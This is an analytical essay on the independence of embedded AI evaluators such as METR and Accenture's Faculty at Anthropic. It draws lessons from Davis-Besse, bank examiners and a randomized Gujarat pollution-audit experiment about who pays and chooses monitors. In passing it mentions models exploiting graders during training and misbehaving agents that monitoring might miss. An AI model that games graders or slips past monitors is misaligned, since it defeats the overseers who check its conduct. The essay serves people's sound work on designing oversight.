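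A regulator's powers are useful only if its staff are prepared to use them. In late 2001 the NRC drafted an order that would have required Davis-Besse to shut down by 31 December because of the danger of cracked nozzles. It then let the plant run until 16 February after the company promised extra precautions. The task force found that the agency had not properly documented its reasons and had not considered corrosion of the lid when it made the decision. The New York Fed's examiners also had strong powers, but Beim found them deferential.

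METR is in a stronger position than bank examiners in one respect, because it can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions, while bank examiners can rarely make theirs public. Publicity is a weaker tool than an order, but it may be the only one available to an evaluator that can't give orders.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag that the comparison with banks works against Anthropic. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. Krell thinks six people are too few to audit a frontier developer. In his experience of security audits, two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He would judge Anthropic by whether it adds embedded researchers as its models become more capable.

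He is right about banks on numbers alone, since six is less than a tenth of the OCC's team at JPMorgan. But a nuclear plant typically has two residents, and those at Davis-Besse had the decisive facts between them. The examiners at JPMorgan failed to follow up notices they had already received. More people would have helped with the volume of documents, and the missing second resident at Davis-Besse surely did some harm. But extra people would not have changed either outcome if they had also treated the signs as routine. Six researchers would do better to cover a few areas properly and publish a list of what they left out.

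AI also changes faster than nuclear power or banking. A resident can spend seven years with much the same reactor, and the corrosion at Davis-Besse developed over about six. The London portfolio is closer to AI's pace, because it tripled within a quarter, between routine reviews. A frontier developer may finish several models in the time it takes an evaluator to agree a contract and write a report. Rules such as a baseline set of inspections are still useful, but whoever writes them will have to revise them for each generation of models.

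Nuclear engineers know of many more ways their systems can fail than AI developers do, but that knowledge did not prevent the hole. The industry had reported corrosion from coolant leaks for more than 30 years before it appeared. In 1993 the NRC and the plant owners considered this fault and decided it was unlikely to become serious because routine inspections would reveal the leak in time. The NRC did not independently check how well those inspections worked. A developer's safety case can contain the same kind of assumption, for instance that monitoring will catch a misbehaving agent before it does damage. A monitor should test that assumption early in the run with planted cases, even if everyone regards the risk as remote.

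The NRC's residents reported to a regional office, which also received the specialists' findings and knew about other plants. Someone there could have connected the facts, although the office failed to do so at Davis-Besse. METR's team at Anthropic has less of this support, since Infobae reports that the agreements bar the rest of METR's staff from the team's work. That protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also keeps colleagues who might ask awkward questions from seeing the evidence. One remedy would be to clear a senior person at METR who does not work at Anthropic. The team could send that person a monthly list of everything it had seen and could not explain, including things that seemed too small to report.

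## Who pays for the monitor and who chooses it

A nuclear plant's managers can't remove its resident inspector because they dislike a report. Evaluators inside an AI company lack this protection, because the company invited them and can decide not to invite them again. A developer can influence an outside checker by paying it, choosing it, deciding whether its access continues, and offering its firm or staff other work. Even a checker it doesn't pay for the evaluation can depend on it in the other three ways, though arguments about independence usually focus on payment.

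### The four levers

Payment can bias a finding even when nobody asks for a favour. Some credit-rating agencies charge the company they rate, and others charge the investors who use the ratings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Strobl and Xia that compared one agency of each kind rating the same companies. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business at stake. The paper also cites Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did. An evaluator can apply this lesson by keeping the people who negotiate with a developer separate from those who write the findings.

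The choice of evaluator can bias the result without changing anyone's judgement. Suppose five honest evaluators are qualified for a job, but one is much harder to alarm than the others. A developer that hires this one will get a mild report that the evaluator sincerely believes. Examining the evaluator's behaviour would not reveal the bias, because it arose before the work began.

The prospect of renewal gives a checker a reason to please the company it is checking. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio, which is in the lowest of its three tiers, more access and better publication rights after its current review. Building trust in stages is reasonable, but SecureBio has to write its review knowing that Anthropic will then make that decision. METR has a similar incentive even though it isn't paid. NPR quotes its disclosure that working with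 unreleased models and using developers' products free of charge "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

An evaluator's other business with a developer can matter more than the fee for the check. Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, is Accenture's AI business, and Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. When the two companies set up the group, Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models. A damaging report from Faculty may therefore hurt colleagues in another part of Accenture.

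Jobs and friendships have a similar effect on individuals. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, has written that rapidly rising pay at AI companies makes it harder for METR to recruit. The same salaries are open to METR's current staff. NPR reports that METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. METR disclosed both facts and has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Such ties would be hard to avoid altogether because the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

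A simple inequality connects the levers. Softening a finding benefits the checker when

a · V > e · L,

where a is the amount by which softening raises the chance that the relationship continues, V is what the relationship is worth, e is the chance that somebody exposes the softening, and L is what the checker would then lose. Suppose a contract is worth $5 million and a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. Softening is then worth $1.5 million to the checker. If nobody ever repeats the work, e is close to zero and honesty costs money every time. If there is a 20% chance of exposure, honesty is the better choice whenever exposure would cost more than $7.5 million.

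Few evaluators would make this calculation deliberately, and the figures are illustrative. But the inequality shows why refusing payment solves only part of the problem. For a nonprofit that studies unreleased models, V is access to those models, which no donor can replace. The inequality also suggests two kinds of remedy. Having someone other than the developer decide on renewal would lower a, and having someone repeat part of the work would raise e.

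### What daily contact adds

An embedded monitor is subject to the same four levers as a visiting auditor, and also works alongside the company's staff. The openness that Anthropic encourages between its staff and METR's researchers makes it easier for the researchers to learn what is going on, but harder for them to write something that will embarrass the people they work beside. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The New York Fed supervisor whom Beim interviewed saw this happen within three weeks.

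Habituation is probably a bigger part of the problem than friendship. A monitor who sits through every meeting hears a good explanation for every oddity. The first time staff restart a run because the model has exploited a grader, a new monitor writes it down. By the twentieth restart, after 19 sensible explanations, the monitor may regard restarts as routine. An auditor who opens the log six months later sees 20 restarts in a row and asks why there were so many. In the earlier detection model, the monitor's coverage grows with time on site, but the chance of recognising a fault may shrink.

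One inexpensive precaution is for monitors to record a concern, and how serious they think it is, before asking staff to explain it. They can change their minds afterwards, but the first judgement stays in the file. Another is to send a random sample of the rollouts the monitor reads to a second reader who has never met the developer's staff. If the two agree at first but later disagree more often, the monitor's idea of what is normal has probably changed.

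Rotating monitors also helps, but each new monitor needs time to learn the developer's systems. If that takes two months, a monitor spends a sixth of a 12-month posting learning, or half of a four-month one. Replacing a few people at a time between runs disrupts the work less than replacing everyone on a fixed date. But rotation alone does little if the developer chooses each replacement. Gujarat, in western India, barred audit firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, yet its audits still contained many false readings.

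### Factories that hired their own auditors

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the factory and the state's pollution board. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, a team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and the board could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

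Audit reports were so cheap that at least some auditors were evidently selling readings they had never taken. Auditors and factories told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and factories that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. Taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000 rupees.

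Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement over two years, 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have this kind of audit. They chose about half at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
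- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

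Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution. The legal limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of these factories complied, but in the repeated readings 59% were over the limit.

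Auditors tended to report false readings just under the limit, so that a factory would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeated readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as the 39% in the table shows.

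Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied when they worked under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from better firms joining the scheme. Higher pay alone cannot explain it either, since a firm with more money could have spent it on careful work at all its factories.

Factories under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audit visit. The drop was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for those far over the limit. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Part of the estimated difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories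 under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues have evidence that those readings were genuine.

### Why no single change gets the credit

Each factory under the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment or repeated readings achieved alone. There were too few factories to test each change separately.

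Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts would work separately. Without repeated readings, a factory could pay a well-paid auditor a little extra to report what the factory wanted. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract customers, however often someone repeated their readings. And if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, an assigned auditor would still have a reason to skip the measurements.

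There is weaker evidence on two of the four changes. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations after declining steadily. Nothing comparable happened under the old system. The timing suggests that the pay caused the jump, but everyone in the new system started receiving it at once, so something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms also appeared to become more accurate at factories under the old system after the colleges had repeated some of the firms' readings there.

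A developer could copy some parts of the experiment more easily than others. The colleges could repeat a reading because a factory's emissions change little from week to week and everybody agreed on the limit. A second team can similarly reread stored rollouts or retest a checkpoint, but it cannot repeat a monitor's impression of a meeting. For live work, it may be better to plant a fault and see whether the monitor reports it. Duflo and colleagues describe a theoretical paper by Rahman that proposes contracts in which an employer secretly changes something and pays the inspector for noticing. The pay should reward accuracy, because a monitor paid more for each fault would soon report too many.

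The experiment also differed from embedded monitoring because no auditor stayed at a factory. It shows how dependence distorts the work of visiting auditors, but it doesn't measure what daily contact would add.

### Five ways to fund a check

The table applies the four levers to five arrangements. The Gujarat entries describe the new system and, in the last row, the pollution board's own inspectors.

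| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | Who can end its access | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Joint business group |
| METR at Anthropic | Donors, with free model use from developers | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | Anthropic | No company money; personal and career ties |
| Resident inspectors at nuclear plants | Plant owners, through fees to the regulator | The regulator | The regulator | Rules on friendships and postings |
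| Pooled fund in Gujarat | A central fund | Random assignment | Nobody at the factory | Auditors could still work for other factories |
| State inspectors in Gujarat | The state | The state | Nobody at the factory | Depends on civil-service rules |

Direct payment by the developer is the quickest arrangement to set up. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding evaluators are unsettled. Direct payment leaves small evaluators the most vulnerable because a single customer may provide a large part of their income, according to a Tech Policy Press plan for funding independent assessments. SecureBio uses a mixed model and asks some for-profit companies to cover the cost of an assessment. If a developer pays, it should at least pay the full fee in advance.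 New York's attorney general obtained a similar concession from the rating agencies in 2008, which stopped companies from waiting to see their ratings before paying.

METR is funded mainly by donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Barnes once wrote that METR would take money from individual employees of AI companies, other than senior decision-makers, as long as those donations made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

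Donations have recently given METR a good deal of independence. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, October 2024) announced about $17 million from a collaborative funding initiative, and in August 2026 METR reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. METR valued the free model use in the Hugging Face investigation at about $400,000, less than 1% of the $71 million, so it could have paid for that use itself. But it could not have bought access to an unreleased model at any price. Donors can also bias a checker, because people who fund research on a danger may be more willing to fund the next project if the last one found evidence of that danger. METR has many donors, which reduces the influence of any one of them, but many probably share the same worries.

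Nuclear regulation shows that industry funding is not harmful in itself. Plant owners pay for their own inspections, but they can't choose the inspector, negotiate the fee or withhold it after a bad report. The main weakness is instead that the regulator's senior staff may hesitate to act against a plant, as they did over Davis-Besse in 2001.

State inspectors have the strongest powers, but there are often too few of them. Gujarat's pollution board oversaw about 20,000 factories. In the year before the experiment, it punished about one in ten of the study's factories that submitted audits by cutting off their water or electricity. Yet the High Court had ordered private audits because people thought the board's inspections were failing. A government that wanted its own inspectors inside AI companies would also have to compete with the companies' salaries.

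A pooled fund that assigns evaluators comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. Developers would pay into it according to, for example, the computing power they use for training. If the fund placed six people at each of four developers at $500,000 a person, it would spend $12 million a year before computing costs. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or $200 million a year, so the price is unlikely to stop such a fund. Asking developers to give up the choice of evaluator is harder. The Gujarat experiment does not show that they would agree, because the researchers raised the money for the central fund and the regulator told the factories to take part.

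### The evaluators' letter and the companies' reply

The letter that evaluators published in September 2026 argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. It also covers findings, access and retaliation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, signed it.

Accenture's appointment does not seem to meet that condition. NPR found that the press releases announcing it did not mention the potential conflict. The best defence of the arrangement is that a large consulting firm has a reputation to protect, so L in the inequality is high. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust their reports. But a firm risks its reputation only if someone might find out that it went easy on a client, and a confidential review of secret systems makes that unlikely.

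Developers have serious reasons for wanting to choose the monitor. One is the fear, reported by The Indian Express, that evaluators could take secrets to a rival. Another is security, because every outsider with access gives thieves another way in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a developer could fairly ask whether another evaluator would handle a similar attack as well.

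The other main argument against choosing monitors at random is that they need the right expertise. A team that can judge biological risks may be unable to assess a reinforcement learning run, so a random draw could send the wrong people. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, supports outside assessments that are rigorous, secure and suited to their purpose, "where appropriate". OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4 and lets the testers use their own methods.

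These arguments justify excluding unsuitable evaluators, but they don't require the developer to choose among the rest. An outside body could list teams with the right skills and security, let the developer object to some for stated reasons, and then choose at random from those left. The more strict teams the developer can exclude, the more likely a lenient one is to be chosen. With five qualified teams, one of them lenient, a random draw picks the lenient one 20% of the time. If the developer can first exclude two strict teams, that rises to 33%, and with a free choice it can be 100%. The outside body should therefore judge the reasons for each objection and publish how many it accepted.

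Brundage and colleagues propose several of the remaining safeguards. They want disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent, and for a body to accredit and discipline auditors. Several of these researchers work for organisations that carry out such evaluations, so they stand to gain if the field grows, though a strict disciplinary body could also cost those organisations business.

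The proposed body resembles the one that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. That body decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and sets fines, but companies still hire and pay their auditors, so accounting does not offer AI companies a complete model. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left that requirement out of the Act. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

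### What the law requires

Illinois's SB 315 is meant to subject developers of frontier models to outside audits, so NPR's report in the autumn that no law made outside evaluation of AI models compulsory looks too sweeping. A duty to undergo an audit doesn't by itself require a developer to admit a monitor during training, and the developer could in principle satisfy it with stored records. For anyone relying on the law, the first things to check are who appoints the auditor and which records the developer must keep until the audit.

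The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain a defence in some lawsuits. Because developers would choose among the designated certifiers, certifiers might compete by being lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did. The 2025 version of AB 1405, another California bill, would create a state register of auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but would not require developers to hire an auditor. Neither version would require a monitor to be present during a training run.

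The European Union has the strongest power over who evaluates a model. Article 92 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to determine compliance, or when the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can do this itself or appoint independent experts, so the developer does not choose the evaluator. The Commission can also request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can use this power only when it has one of these reasons, and the power does not extend to stationing a monitor at the company.

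How much the experts would see is less certain. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, commented on the Commission's draft rules for these proceedings. It pointed out that outside evaluators can typically only send a model questions and read its answers, which limits how rigorous their work can be. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that sets out when developers need independent assessments. Developers who sign it find their own assessors.

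The FRONTIER Act is still only a bill. An article in Fortune (2026) supports it, arguing that it would make independent verification a profession outside the AI companies and give insurers a trusted basis for judging catastrophic risks, which they now lack. The article describes verification of systems that a company wants to deploy, which would come after most of the training. Insurers could be useful customers for such checks, because an insurer that has to pay for an accident would want to learn about problems early. But if the developer still hires the verifier and only shows the insurer the result, the incentives remain much as they were in Gujarat.

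### Five questions to ask about any checker

1. After a damaging report, who decides whether the checker gets paid again?
2. Could the developer have turned down a stricter checker without giving anyone outside a reason?
3. Can the developer reduce or end the checker's access once it has seen the findings?
4. What else does the checker's employer sell to the developer, and how soon may its staff go to work there?
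5. Will somebody whom the developer did not choose repeat part of the work?

If the developer controls the answers to the first three questions, readers should treat a clean report like a reference that a job applicant chose. It may well be accurate, but readers should give more weight to any criticism in it. The fifth question deserves the most attention because a good answer to it makes up for some bad answers to the others. For example, a checker who depends on the developer still has a reason to be careful if they expect someone to repeat 20% of the work.

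Under the terms announced so far, Faculty does badly on the first four questions. METR's team at Anthropic does well on the first question and on outside business, but Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. Neither arrangement provides for anyone to repeat the work. That would be the easiest of the five to change, since Anthropic could give a second team a random sample of the records the first team examined.
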